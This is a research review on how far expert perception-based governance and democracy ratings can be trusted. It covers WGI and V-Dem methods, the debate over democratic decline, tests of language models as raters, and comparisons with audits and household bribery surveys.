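Researchers could better distinguish changes in governance from raters' reactions to economic growth by studying growth that has little to do with governance. When the world oil price rises, for example, an oil exporter's economy may boom within months, long before its courts could change much. If its rule of law ratings rose just as quickly, raters would probably be responding to the boom. Records of what the courts did in those months would strengthen the test.

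The size of the effect matters more than whether it exists. Suppose a boom raises all three sources' signals for the invented country by 0.4. The sources have a combined weight of 0.875, so the estimate rises by 0.35, from 1.0 to 1.35, while the published margin stays at ±0.58.

### What the sensitivity tests can show

Jiang and colleagues tested how much the 2025 scores depend on the World Bank's choices. They left out each of the 35 sources in turn, gave all sources equal weight, and stopped reusing old values in years when a source had no new data.

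| Change to the calculation | Correlation with the standard scores | Effect on precision or on individual countries |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out one source at a time | 0.96 to 1.00 | Not measured by the correlation |
| Give all sources equal weight (2024 scores) | 0.97 or higher | In the previous version, up to 24% of countries fell outside their published margins |
| Do not carry old values forward | Above 0.99 | Standard errors for 2024 rise by 3% to 8%, and a few countries with little data change more |

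The tests are good evidence that no single source determines the overall ranking and that the choice of weights has a limited effect on it. Individual countries' scores can be more sensitive to the weights. Kaufmann and Kraay ran the equal-weights test on the 2023 scores from the previous version of the WGI and also found correlations of at least 0.97. Yet the equally weighted estimate fell outside the published 90% margin for 24% of countries on political stability and 17% on rule of law, compared with less than 5% on each of the other four dimensions. A researcher who studies one country's courts should therefore check whether its score depends on the weights.

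Some of the agreement in these tests is also automatic. The average of nine unrelated columns of random numbers correlates at about 0.94 with the average of any eight of them, because the two averages share eight columns. The typical country has about nine sources, and leaving out a source that never covered it changes even less. A correlation of 0.96 or more is therefore fairly easy to get.

More importantly, none of these tests can detect an error that all the sources share. Suppose every source measures a country's true level of governance plus the same halo, which has half the variance of governance and is uncorrelated with it. With enough sources, their individual errors average out, and every version of the index measures governance plus the halo. The versions would correlate almost perfectly with one another, whatever the weights, but each would correlate with true governance at only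 1/√1.5, or 0.82. Agreement between versions is evidence of reliability, meaning that similar calculations give similar results. To check whether those results are correct, researchers need evidence from outside the pool of ratings, such as audits or court records.

### Which differences and changes the scores can detect

The margins of error still allow many comparisons between countries. Jiang and colleagues count two countries as different if their 90% intervals do not overlap. By this rule, more than 60% of pairs differed in 2024, ranging from 55% for political stability to 69% for voice and accountability and for rule of law. Many of these comparisons are easy because one country is governed well and the other badly, but countries with similar institutions are harder to separate. In Kaufmann and Kraay's example from the previous version, Zambia scored higher than Guatemala on government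 effectiveness, but their intervals overlapped. Mauritius scored clearly higher than both.

If two countries each have a margin of ±0.58, their scores must be at least 1.16 apart for their intervals not to overlap, but an ordinary test at the 90% level requires a gap of only about 0.82 if their errors are independent. Overlapping intervals are therefore weak evidence that two countries are equally well governed. Correlated errors would increase the required gap. If the true margins were ±0.77, the intervals would overlap unless the gap was at least 1.54.

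Changes over time are much harder to detect. Averaged across the six dimensions, about 7% of economies improved enough between 2004 and 2024 that their intervals for the two years did not overlap, and about 6% declined by that much. Detectable declines were most common in voice and accountability (around 12% of economies) and rule of law (about 8%). In government effectiveness, only about 0.5% of economies, or roughly one, had a detectable decline, although 35% appear to have declined if the margins of error are ignored.

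Very few changes are detectable over shorter periods. In the previous version of the WGI, Kaufmann and Kraay found that only 0.2% of one-year changes, 3% of five-year changes and 7% of ten-year changes passed the same test. Even from 1996 to 2023, the share was 13%. Using narrower 68% intervals raised that share to a third, but also increased the risk of mistaking noise for change.

The test will miss some real changes because it assumes that the errors in the two years' scores are independent. If a rater is always too harsh on a country, the error is the same in both years and drops out of the difference between the scores. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing only sources that covered the country in both years. Even so, if a government weakened a regulator or a court within a year or two, the WGI would be unlikely to show a statistically clear change in that time.

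## Experiments and coder-level studies: how expert raters err

Statistical tests that compare ratings with other ratings cannot detect an error that every rater shares. Studies of the raters themselves come closer to detecting one. Most of these studies concern V-Dem, which publishes each expert's individual ratings. *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (Little and Meng, 2024) prompted much of this research by asking whether democracy is really declining worldwide or experts have become more pessimistic.

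### Three kinds of error

An expert may use the rating scale differently from colleagues, know too little about the country, or hold a mistaken belief that colleagues share.

V-Dem's item response model is best at correcting for differences in how experts use the scale. It also limits the errors that uninformed experts introduce, because it gives less weight to experts who often disagree with their colleagues. But if most of a country's experts rely on the same inaccurate newspaper, the model will give less weight to a better-informed expert who disagrees with them.

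The model cannot remove a mistaken belief that all the experts share. Suppose that every expert on a country becomes gloomier in the same year, so that their perceptions of oversight all fall by b. The probability that an expert answers "likely" or better becomes

P = Φ((z − b − τ)/σ)

For an expert with a threshold (τ) of 0.4 and a typical error (σ) of 0.5, a true level (z) of 0.6 gives a probability of 66% when b is zero. The probability falls to 50% if b rises to 0.2, or if oversight really declines from 0.6 to 0.4 with no change in anyone's mood. Recruiting more experts would not help V-Dem distinguish the two cases, because the ratings would look the same in both.

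Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues, in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024), reply to Little and Meng on behalf of V-Dem. They accept that the model would probably miss a change if all of a country's experts became stricter or more lenient together. V-Dem tries to prevent this by asking about specific matters, such as election violence, and defining each possible answer. Since 2020, it has also asked newly recruited experts to rate selected dates back to 1900, so that they judge the present against a longer past. There is some evidence that the frame of reference matters, since the experts who rate 1789–1920 tend to be less strict than those who rate recent years.

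### Where experts disagree

Little and Meng calculate that the standard deviation among experts who answer the same V-Dem question is usually 20–25% of the scale, or nearly one point on most questions. Disagreement varies widely between countries. In *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes*, Weidmann, Faulborn and García (2025) found a typical standard deviation of around 0.25 points for Switzerland and Denmark but around 1.25 for Rwanda and Libya. With six experts and independent errors, the standard error of a simple average would be about 0.1 points for the first pair and 0.5 for the second. Experts disagreed more about poorer and less democratic countries, where independent information is often hardest to get, so the ratings for those countries are the least certain.

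If experts disagree widely about Rwanda, some of them are using the scale very differently or are wrong. Experts may agree about Denmark because they all rely on its good reputation, so their agreement does not prove that its ratings are accurate.

Expert disagreement also varies with the question asked. Knutsen and colleagues compared a question about whether parties boycotted an election with one about whether the election was free and fair overall. They found no systematic pattern in disagreement about boycotts, but experts disagreed more about whether elections were free and fair when rating recent years and less democratic countries. Experts should therefore be more reliable when asked whether a legislature held a hearing than when asked whether it is an effective check, although the question about hearings covers less of what researchers want to know.

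Experts' political ideology seems to bias their ratings less than one might expect. Knutsen and colleagues cite a 2022 study by McMann and others that tested whether experts favoured countries that shared their values in V-Dem's corruption ratings. Strong supporters of liberal democracy were no more likely than other experts to rate liberal countries as less corrupt, and supporters of free markets did not favour free-market economies. This is good evidence against ideological favouritism, but it does not rule out bias from a belief that experts of every ideology share.

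#### Recent events and older ratings

Recent events may also influence experts' ratings of earlier years, a possibility that Nils Weidmann examined in a 2024 article. For example, an expert who has just watched a president defy a court may conclude that the court was already weak a decade ago.

V-Dem's experts can revise their old ratings during annual updates. Knutsen and colleagues compared the 2019 and 2023 editions for the 23 expert-coded indicators behind the electoral democracy index. Fewer than 1.4% of experts had changed their scores on any indicator, and the changes were not systematically more pessimistic. Recent events therefore do not seem to lead many experts to revise past ratings. The comparison does not cover experts who rate earlier years for the first time after a dramatic event.

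Knutsen and colleagues also present this result as evidence against growing pessimism, but it is weak evidence. If experts had become stricter and lowered their old ratings too, the two changes would partly cancel out and the trend would be more accurate. The greater danger is that experts apply a stricter standard to new years and leave their old ratings alone, which would create a false decline without any revisions.

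### The dispute over democratic decline

Little and Meng looked for indicators that require little judgment, meaning that several experts with the necessary information would give the same answer, as they would about a candidate's share of the vote. They reasoned that if leaders around the world were successfully undermining democracy, ruling parties should be losing fewer elections.

They found no such trend. Ruling parties have lost elections at a roughly constant rate since the late 1990s, and winners' shares of votes and seats have, if anything, declined. Multiparty competition has not become rarer. The evidence on the press is mixed. The number of journalists in jail has risen since about 2000, but the number murdered has fallen since about 2008.

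Their data on term limits are the most relevant to constraints because they include leaders who tried to break a rule. Between 2000 and 2018, 234 leaders reached the end of a term and could not legally run again. Sixty made a serious attempt to stay, all in authoritarian or partly authoritarian regimes, and 34 succeeded. The rate of evasion shows no clear trend. The failures are some evidence that constraints worked, but the success rate does not measure how strong constraints are in general, because leaders who expect to fail may never try.

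Little and Meng averaged 12 indicators into an index, which kept rising slowly after 2000 and in 2020 was close to its highest level. Over the same period, average V-Dem and Freedom House scores declined modestly.

#### Two explanations for the gap

Little and Meng formalised the possibility of expert bias in a simple model. If all the experts receive the same misleading information, then

change in average score = real change + change in the shared bias

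The bias could grow because the media report more attacks on democracy, even if leaders behave as before. Experts might also raise their standards, or interpret events abroad in light of their worries about the United States. In a dataset of reported events that Little and Meng used, the number of events per affected country more than doubled between 2000 and 2018. This fits their explanation, but journalists may have reported more attacks because there were more.

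The alternative is that leaders have switched to subtler methods, such as pressuring newspaper owners, which experts notice but election data don't capture. Little and Meng doubt that this explains the whole gap, because leaders who had become better at subtle manipulation should be winning more often. But they accept that some leaders may have become less popular and used manipulation to offset the loss, in which case election results would look stable while democracy got worse. They conclude that the evidence for a major global decline is insufficient, but they don't claim that no decline has occurred.

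#### V-Dem's reply

Knutsen and colleagues argue that Little and Meng's index measures something different from V-Dem's ratings. Most of its indicators concern elections, whereas recent attacks on democracy have often targeted courts, the media and civil society. V-Dem's ratings of elections have declined less often than its ratings of free expression and censorship.

Some of the indicators also have a low ceiling. On a seven-point scale for legislative competition, the bottom five categories all describe legislatures in which the opposition won no seats. A government could weaken its opponents considerably without its country leaving the top category. The index also gives term limits the same weight as the right to vote, although many parliamentary democracies have no term limits. Knutsen and colleagues point out that Turkey adopted term limits under Recep Tayyip Erdoğan as part of a change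 that centralised power. In addition, 43% of the index's country–year observations lack at least a quarter of the indicators.

The line between facts and judgments is also less clear than it sounds. Two people who coded the same elections for NELDA, one of Little and Meng's main sources, agreed in 83% of cases on average, but in only 58% on the hardest question.

These criticisms of the index are convincing, and Little and Meng advise against using it to compare countries. The criticisms are a weaker defence of the experts, whose ratings could be wrong even if the index is poor. Knutsen and colleagues therefore also tested for pessimism directly. Between 2012 and 2022, electoral democracy clearly declined in 32 countries and clearly improved in 11, while more than 100 had no clear change. Annual changes also did not become more similar across countries.

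Both findings are evidence against a general pessimism among experts that lowers every country's score equally, but they don't rule out a more selective bias. News about democratic decline concentrates on certain countries, and experts on those countries might become stricter while experts on Norway or Uruguay do not.

#### Predicting the ratings from observable facts

Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues, in *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (2024), found a better way to use facts that require little judgment, by learning from data how raters had weighed such facts in the past rather than choosing the weights themselves. They collected 26 indicators, including vote shares, seat shares, changes of government and the right to vote. They then trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict each democracy index from these indicators. The training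 data came from before 2000, when few people were talking about democratic decline.

The trained model then predicted scores for later years. If raters kept translating facts into scores as they had before 2000, the published scores should match the predictions, and if raters became harsher, the published scores should be lower. The table shows averages across countries, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Index | | 2005 | 2012 | 2017 | 2022 |
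|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem, electoral democracy | Published | 0.518 | 0.531 | 0.521 | 0.494 |
| | Predicted | 0.518 | 0.533 | 0.553 | 0.542 |
| Freedom House | Published | 0.586 | 0.565 | 0.555 | 0.526 |
| | Predicted | 0.607 | 0.633 | 0.652 | 0.641 |
| Polity | Published | 0.682 | 0.700 | 0.707 | no data |
| | Predicted | 0.672 | 0.693 | 0.709 | 0.688 |

Polity's scores closely match the predictions based on observable facts. V-Dem's do too until about 2012, but by 2022 they differ from the predictions by 0.048. Between 2017 and 2022, V-Dem's average fell by 0.027 and the prediction by 0.011, so observable facts account for about two-fifths of that decline. For Freedom House, the gap is more than twice as large. Weitzel and colleagues suggest that Freedom House changed how it worked. Around 2006 it reworded some questions and increased its analysts from 14 to 23, and it had 128 by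 the 2023 report. They conclude that its ratings are probably unreliable for measuring change over time.

V-Dem's gap may have arisen either because its experts became too pessimistic or because they noticed attacks that the 26 indicators miss. V-Dem's ratings fell well below the predictions in countries including Hungary, India and Turkey. Experts often cite these countries as examples of subtle attacks on democracy, but heavy media coverage could also have made raters harsher there, so the list fits both explanations.

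Weitzel and colleagues argue that a serious loss of media freedom should eventually help the ruling party at elections, where their method would detect it. They also checked that the method could detect the democratic downturns of the 1930s and 1970s, but many of those involved coups and closed parliaments, which are much easier to observe than pressure on a judge. The method measures consistency, so it cannot determine whether the pre-2000 ratings were accurate. Two of these researchers, John Gerring and Daniel Pemstein, also co-wrote V-Dem's reply, which makes their partial support for Little and Meng more notable.

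#### Are the experts unusually pessimistic?

Bright Line Watch, a group that American political scientists formed in 2017 to monitor threats to democracy, regularly surveys academics in the field. Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues, in *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* (2024), used these surveys to check whether the most engaged experts were the most pessimistic. Academics who answered many surveys rated American democracy about the same as those who answered few. In October 2022, those who posted about democracy on Twitter at least weekly rated American democracy 66 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for those who did not use Twitter.

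They also tested whether V-Dem recruits pessimists. Of 544 academics who answered the relevant questions in 2023, V-Dem had invited 60 to rate countries. On average, the invited academics gave higher ratings than the others to 12 of 13 countries. Those who had worked for V-Dem, or were willing to, gave higher ratings to all 13.

This is fairly good evidence that V-Dem does not select unusually gloomy academics, at least in the United States. But it compares political scientists with one another, so it would miss pessimism shared across the profession. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues acknowledge this and note that their surveys began in 2017, after the period in which Little and Meng think the bias may have started.

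When Bright Line Watch asked whether the United States met each of 30 democratic principles, the share of academics who thought it did ranged from 9% to 90% across the principles, compared with 15% to 56% for the public. The academics seem to have judged each principle more independently, while many members of the public may have shown a halo effect, basing their answers on a general impression.

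#### An experiment on V-Dem's experts

Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025), in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, surveyed 334 V-Dem experts, about a fifth of those who rated countries in 2024. The researchers preregistered most of their analyses, and Little and Meng commented on the design. Of the experts surveyed, 88% thought that democracy had declined worldwide over the past decade, and those who were more pessimistic about the world were also more pessimistic about their country of expertise.

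Marquardt and colleagues varied the order of the questions to test whether experts' views of global democracy influenced their judgments of their own country. About half of the experts answered the question on global democracy first, which should have brought any pessimism to mind before they judged their own country. The experts also rated trends in local restaurant quality, which should have nothing to do with democracy. The answer scale ran from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial improvement).

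| Trend in the expert's country | Local questions first | Global question first | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 0.35 | 0.31 | −0.04 (−0.11 to 0.02) |
| Restaurant quality | 0.71 | 0.63 | −0.08 (−0.14 to −0.02) |

Thinking about global democracy made experts more pessimistic about restaurants but had no clear effect on their views of local democracy. Marquardt and colleagues interpret this as a sign that experts can keep their specialist judgments separate from their general mood. That may be true, but the interval for the effect on views of local democracy includes −0.08, so the experiment cannot rule out an effect as large as the one on restaurants.

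Changing the order of two questions is also a weak treatment, because experts who have read about democratic decline for ten years already hold their beliefs, and a reminder may add little. A stronger experiment would show some experts alarming news about other countries and others neutral news, then give them all the same description of an invented country to rate.

Marquardt and colleagues also compared the experts' beliefs with their V-Dem ratings. Among experts on the same country, those who saw less global decline tended to record less decline between 2012 and 2023. For the indicators in the liberal democracy index, the gap between the most pessimistic and most optimistic global views was associated with a difference in recorded change of 0.09 of an indicator's full scale. The association with views of the expert's own country was stronger, at 0.16. They conclude that global pessimism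 plays a minor role at most.

The effect is small compared with the scale, but so is the decline in dispute. The experts' average global view was 0.18, and a neutral view would be 0.5. If the association were entirely causal, neutral experts would have recorded changes that were higher by

0.09 × (0.5 − 0.18) = 0.029

The average recorded change among these experts was about −0.03, so global pessimism could in principle account for nearly all of it. The association is probably not entirely due to pessimism affecting country ratings, since an expert who sees decline in one country may assume that the rest of the world is similar. But the result is too uncertain to rule out an important effect of bias on the global average.

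#### What the evidence settles

Little and Meng and their critics agree that the decline in the average country's score is small, that election results alone do not show a large global decline, and that some individual countries have become much less democratic. V-Dem also accepts that its model could not correct for all of a country's experts shifting at the same time. Freedom House's long-term trend is the least trustworthy because its method changed.

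Nobody has shown that V-Dem's experts became biased, and several reasonable tests have found no such bias. But a bias of only 0.03 to 0.05 could create or hide the global trend, and none of the tests could reliably detect one that small. A researcher should therefore not build a model that assumes checks on power have weakened slightly worldwide.

Large changes in single countries are more credible. The gap of 0.048 between V-Dem's average rating and the prediction took about a decade to develop, while the US electoral democracy score fell by twice as much in 2025 alone. A shared bias could still have exaggerated the American decline, but it would have to be much larger and more sudden than any bias these studies suggest worldwide.

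### Language models as raters

Large language models (LLMs) can rate countries much faster and more cheaply than human experts. They also have no professional stake in the decline of democracy. But they learn from text that includes the same experts' work and the news those experts read.

Weidmann and colleagues gave two LLMs, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama-3.1 70B, the questions that V-Dem's experts answer. The models rated 171 countries for 2023 on 54 indicators (53 in the version published in 2026). They received the country's name and the question's wording, but no documents. Within a typical country, the ratings correlated with V-Dem's at 0.64 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for Llama.

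The models erred in opposite directions. GPT-4o rated about 80% of countries lower than the experts did, by 0.28 points on average across all countries. Llama rated 97% of them higher, with an average difference of 0.5 points. Both were close to the experts where the experts agreed with one another and further away where the experts disagreed, which made the LLMs less helpful in the cases where a second opinion would be most valuable.

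Averaging the two models reduced the difference to about 0.1 points, but only because one model's ratings were too low and the other's too high by V-Dem's standards. If both had been too high, the average would have been too. Weidmann and colleagues therefore recommend measuring each model's bias before combining them. This requires trustworthy human ratings, so LLMs cannot yet replace the experts who produce them.

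#### Newer models and changed ratings

In *JEV versus LLMs*, Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026) repeated the test in autumn 2026 with three newer models. JEV, made by TypeSafe, chooses among fixed answers and gives a probability for each instead of writing text. The other two were GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, and Qwen3.8-27B, whose weights are public. JEV's ratings had an average correlation of 0.68 with V-Dem's, compared with 0.63 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.59 for Qwen. The older GPT-4o also scored 0.63 by the same calculation, so GPT-6 Luna was no closer to the experts. Denney and DiGiuseppe did not test the most capable models of 2026.

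All the models did worse on ratings that had changed since the previous year. Overall accuracy can hide this weakness because most ratings stay the same from one year to the next. If 95 of 100 ratings were unchanged, a model that repeated last year's ratings would get 95 right and miss all five changes. It would look accurate in a comparison of countries but would not detect that a legislature had stopped investigating the executive.

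The poorer results on changed ratings suggest that the models rely on memory, but don't prove it. Some changes in V-Dem's scores probably come from noise, such as a new expert joining the panel, and no model could predict those from facts about the country. Researchers could check this by looking only at changes on which most of the country's experts agreed.

#### Agreement or recall?

V-Dem's ratings are public, so an LLM may have learned them, or articles that discuss them, during training. Its agreement with V-Dem would then not be independent evidence that either is right. Weidmann and colleagues used ratings that V-Dem released after GPT-4o and Llama were trained. These two models could not have copied the 2023 scores, but they could have learned the 2022 scores, which are nearly identical. The three newer models were trained after the release, so they could have learned the 2023 scores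 as well.

*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (Songhori, 2026) is a clear example of the problem. In *The Narrow Corridor*, the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty survives when the state and civil society are both strong and balance each other. Songhori asked four LLMs to score state power and society's power from 0 to 10 in 12 countries, usually decade by decade up to 2020. For each period, each model listed important events, then gave its scores while able to see its earlier scores.

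Most countries ended up where Acemoglu and Robinson's book places them. The United Kingdom and India, for instance, had strong states and strong societies, while China's state dominated its society. But the scoring instructions named the book. In the example that Songhori prints, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 lists British reforms of the 1830s and then says that Acemoglu and Robinson use the period as a case of balanced growth. The model evidently had information about the book's conclusions before it gave a score.

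Songhori also compared Claude's scores with V-Dem's, both the scores themselves and the changes between periods. Changes are a harder test, because two series that both rise over two centuries will correlate even if the rises happened at different times. The table shows some of the rank correlations for society's power, which Songhori compared with V-Dem's civil society index.

| Country | Scores | Changes between periods |
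|---|---|---|
| China | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| France | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| Chile | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| United Kingdom | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| Iran | 0.45 | 0.60 |

For changes, agreement was weaker in six of the 12 countries and stronger in the other six. Five of the countries have only six or eight periods to compare, so their correlations are imprecise. For state power, agreement on changes was close to zero in many countries. That result is less informative because the V-Dem indicator used covers only territorial control and hardly varies in established states.

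The four models agreed fairly well about changes, with a reliability coefficient of roughly 0.7, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Songhori warns that this agreement could come from shared training data. Translating the instructions into other languages changed the scores little, but the models often still reasoned in English, so this result is weak evidence that they drew on different sources.

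An LLM that recalls V-Dem's ratings would be a particular problem for an index that weights its sources by agreement, such as the WGI. The WGI's Unobserved Components Model would treat the recalled ratings as new evidence, just as it would treat copied expert ratings.

Researchers can reduce the problem by giving a model evidence to read instead of relying on its recall. Denney and DiGiuseppe did this with 18 British party manifestos. GPT-6 Luna rated each sentence, and the averages correlated at 0.98 with experts' placements of the manifestos on economic policy. Rating sentences is easier than rating a country, and the placements were already public, so recall may have helped too. To study oversight, a researcher could supply recent court rulings or transcripts of legislative hearings with the names removed. Human experts could rate the same documents, and anyone who doubted a score could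 check it against the text.

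## Comparisons with audits, household surveys and regulators' records

Some researchers have checked perception-based ratings against outside evidence. Most of this work concerns corruption, because engineers can measure missing materials and households can recall bribes. It is harder to check whether a regulator can restrain a large organisation, and the evidence for that comes mainly from statutes, appointments and enforcement records.

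### Villagers and engineers in Java

*Corruption Perceptions vs. Corruption Reality* (Olken, 2009) compares what Indonesian villagers believed about a road project with what engineers found in the road. The study covered 477 villages in Java that were building short gravel roads under a national programme, typically for about $8,800. A village committee bought the materials and hired the workers, so its members could steal by overstating prices, quantities or wages.

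When a road was finished, engineers dug ten holes at random points, each 40 centimetres square, and measured the rock, sand and gravel. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken also had four test roads built, to learn how much material normally disappears during construction. His measure of corruption is

missing expenditure = ln(reported cost) − ln(estimated cost)

The average was 0.24, meaning that the committees reported spending about 27% more than the roads had cost. Interviewers also asked 3,691 adults how likely it was that someone had diverted money from the project. About 36% saw some likelihood or would not answer. Olken counted refusals as suspicion because many of those who refused seemed uncomfortable saying that there was corruption.

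The villagers' beliefs were only weakly related to missing expenditure. When missing expenditure was 10% higher (0.264 instead of 0.24), the share of villagers who suspected corruption was only 0.3 percentage points higher. At that rate, about 3 more villagers in 100 would suspect corruption on an average road than on one with no missing expenditure. Even this weak relationship was not statistically significant until Olken adjusted for how corrupt each person thought the president was. The adjustment works like V-Dem's vignettes, since everyone was rating the same man. Errors in the engineers' measurements do not seem to explain the weakness. When Olken split the samples from each road in two and used one half to correct for errors in the other, the estimated effect rose only from 0.109 to 0.128.

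A better explanation is that villagers know what sand costs but cannot see how much of it is in a road. Their suspicions rose with inflated prices but hardly at all with missing quantities. On average, the committees did not inflate prices, and missing quantities accounted for nearly all the missing money. Officials may well have chosen to steal this way because their neighbours could not see it.

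Perceptions were also misleading about the causes of corruption. People in ethnically mixed villages suspected more corruption, but the engineers found less of it there. Olken suggests that villagers who trusted one another less went to more of the project's monitoring meetings, and that their attendance discouraged theft. If the same happens at the national level, a country with suspicious citizens and an aggressive press could get worse corruption ratings than its officials' conduct deserves.

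### Experts and households in eight African cities

Governance indices rely more on experts than on villagers. In *Peut-on se fier aux bases de données internationales sur la Corruption ?*, Razafindrakoto and Roubaud (2006) tested experts directly. Between 2001 and 2003, national statistical offices surveyed 35,534 adults in the main cities of eight African countries, asking among other things whether officials' corruption had personally affected them in the past year. Razafindrakoto and Roubaud then asked 348 researchers, aid workers, officials and politicians to choose a country and guess what percentage of residents had said yes.

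| Country | Residents who reported corruption | Experts' average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Côte d'Ivoire | 16.5% | 58.2% |
| Madagascar | 16.3% | 54.0% |
| Burkina Faso | 15.2% | 38.0% |
| Senegal | 10.8% | 50.8% |
| Mali | 10.1% | 49.1% |
| Togo | 9.6% | 59.2% |
| Benin | 8.7% | 53.7% |
| Niger | 8.2% | 53.4% |
| All eight | 13.1% | 52.3% |

The experts guessed four times the reported rate, and 94% of them guessed too high. An index can overstate corruption in every country and still rank the countries correctly, but the experts also got the order wrong. Across the eight countries, their guesses had a correlation of −0.13 with what residents reported. The correlation with the WGI's control of corruption score was stronger, at −0.67 (negative because a high WGI score means less corruption). The experts and the WGI's raters seem to have shared an impression of each country that had little to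 do with everyday bribery.

With only eight countries, however, the 95% interval for the correlation of −0.13 runs from about −0.77 to 0.63, so a moderately good ranking is still possible. The countries were also hard to rank because their reported rates were all between 8% and 17%, though experts could probably have distinguished any of them from Denmark easily.

Togo looks like a clear case of a halo effect. Experts thought it the most corrupt of the eight countries, although its residents reported less corruption than average. Razafindrakoto and Roubaud think that the regime's authoritarianism influenced the experts' view of bribery. Fear of reporting bribes to a government survey seems unlikely to explain the residents' answers, because they were evidently willing to criticise the state. Fewer than 10% told the same interviewers that democracy worked well in their country, against an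 average of 61% across the eight.

Experts who said they knew governance well were slightly more accurate, guessing about 6 points lower than the others, but those who said they knew the country well guessed 6 or 7 points higher. Experts who wanted the state to act only as a referee in the economy, or who thought the country had too many civil servants, overestimated corruption by about 5 to 7 points more than the rest. Tests of V-Dem's corruption ratings found no such political bias. V-Dem chooses its experts more carefully and asks them to pick from defined answers, which may explain the difference.

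Household surveys can also track changes that experts might miss. In Madagascar, where the statistical office had asked about bribery repeatedly since 1995, the share of victims fell until 2001. It then doubled within a year, after a disputed presidential election.

### What corruption scores reflect besides bribery

In *What Do Corruption Indices Measure?*, Donchev and Ujhelyi (2013) made a similar comparison for many more countries. They used a United Nations crime survey in which interviewers asked people whether an official had requested or expected a bribe from them in the past year. In the round from about 2000, an average of 10.4% said yes, ranging from 0.1% in the United Kingdom to 36% in Uganda.

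On its own, the bribery rate predicted the WGI's corruption score well. But when Donchev and Ujhelyi controlled for income, religion, legal tradition and other national characteristics, most of the relationship disappeared. Even at the top of the 95% interval, 10 more bribery victims per 100 people worsened a country's score by little more than a fifth of a standard deviation. Among countries with the same bribery rate, those that were richer, had more Protestants or had a British legal tradition were rated less corrupt.

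Latvia and Ukraine had almost the same bribery rate, but Latvia, which was richer and 14% Protestant, ranked 15 places higher in the WGI. Argentina and Colombia had nearly identical WGI scores, although bribery was much less common in Argentina.

These results may arise because raters who know little about a country's officials use its wealth as a clue, which is sensible if rich countries usually have less corruption. Their scores could then be decent guesses, but an economist could not use them to test whether wealth reduces corruption. Another possible explanation is that the scores contain real information about embezzlement and political corruption, which a survey about bribes cannot detect. Donchev and Ujhelyi exclude this possibility by assuming that corruption is a single quantity, so that petty and grand corruption rise and fall together.

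Repeating the analysis with a survey of 5,193 firms about the share of revenue that goes on unofficial payments produced much the same pattern. This makes it less likely that the results come from asking only ordinary citizens, but the firm survey still leaves out theft from the treasury and the buying of laws. The findings on religion and legal tradition are harder to defend as real information, because income was the only characteristic examined that reliably predicted how much bribery people experienced. The advantage of Protestant and common-law countries therefore looks more like reputation.

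Large countries scored as more corrupt than small ones with the same bribery rate, perhaps because raters notice the number of cases rather than the rate. An increase in bribery changed the scores less where bribery was already common, so they distinguish poorly among the most corrupt countries. *Perception vs. Experience* (2019) also finds that perceptions of corruption and reported bribery correlate less closely than they would if people judged mainly from experience.

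### From petty corruption to large organisations

None of these studies tested whether an institution could stop a powerful organisation. Razafindrakoto and Roubaud deliberately left out public contracts and embezzlement, which households rarely see. They attribute the experts' errors to experts' social distance from ordinary people. But an economist who has never bribed a clerk may know the finance ministry or the telecoms regulator well, so the fourfold overestimate is a poor guide to how wrong experts are about the oversight of large companies.

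Olken's finding probably generalises better, because it depends on what people can hide. A multinational can conceal things in many more places than a village road committee can, and outsiders often have no market price to compare with its accounts. Perceptions of how well a state supervises such a company would then mostly follow what is visible, such as scandals, hearings and large fines. This is an inference from a study of village roads, but complex organisations are unlikely to be easier for outsiders to monitor.

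*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) reports an experiment on the same road programme. The government raised the share of projects it audited from 4% to 100% in randomly chosen villages, and missing expenditure fell by eight percentage points. Encouraging more villagers to take part in monitoring had little effect on average. Evidently, specialist inspectors can constrain people even where monitoring by their neighbours fails. But these auditors were checking small projects for the government that funded them, and a regulator may have far less leverage over a company that employs more specialists than the regulator does.

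### Scoring regulators' legal independence

Political scientists studying regulators themselves have mostly started with the law. The best-known index, by Fabrizio Gilardi, uses 21 questions to measure how far a statute protects an agency from politicians. He scores each answer from 0 to 1. For example, a law scores 1 if it forbids reappointing the agency's head, 0.5 if it allows one reappointment and 0 if it allows several. Gilardi (2005) applied the index to 106 regulators in 17 European countries. Those that supervised markets, especially utilities, had more legal independence than those responsible for matters such as food safety and the environment.

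Gilardi averages the questions within five groups, then averages the groups. One group has six questions about the agency's head, so each counts for 1/5 × 1/6, or about 3% of the total. The fifth group has only one question, on whether the agency shares its responsibilities with another body, so that question counts for 20%. A law that banned reappointment would raise the index by at most 0.03, while sharing the agency's responsibilities with a ministry could lower it by up to 0.2.

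In *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies*, Hanretty and Koop object that this last question is about an agency's powers rather than its independence. An agency with broad powers can still use them as ministers wish. They put Gilardi's questions to regulators around the world, received answers from 175, and estimated the weights with an item response model like V-Dem's. Four questions had no sensible relationship with the rest: the one on shared responsibilities, two on who appoints the head and the board, and one on reporting to the legislature.

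The table shows some of the remaining questions, with the weights later used in *Shall the law set them free?* (Hanretty and Koop, 2012).

| Question | Answers, from least to most independent | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| May the head hold other public offices? | Yes; only with the executive's permission; no | 1.52 |
| Does the law state that the agency is independent? | No; yes | 1.09 |
| Can the head serve again? | More than once; once; no | 1.06 |
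| Can the government dismiss the head? | For various reasons; only for reasons unrelated to policy; no | 0.58 |
| Who controls the budget? | The executive or legislature; an audit office or court; the agency | 0.16 |
| Where does the money come from? | Government grants; grants and industry fees; industry fees | 0.13 |

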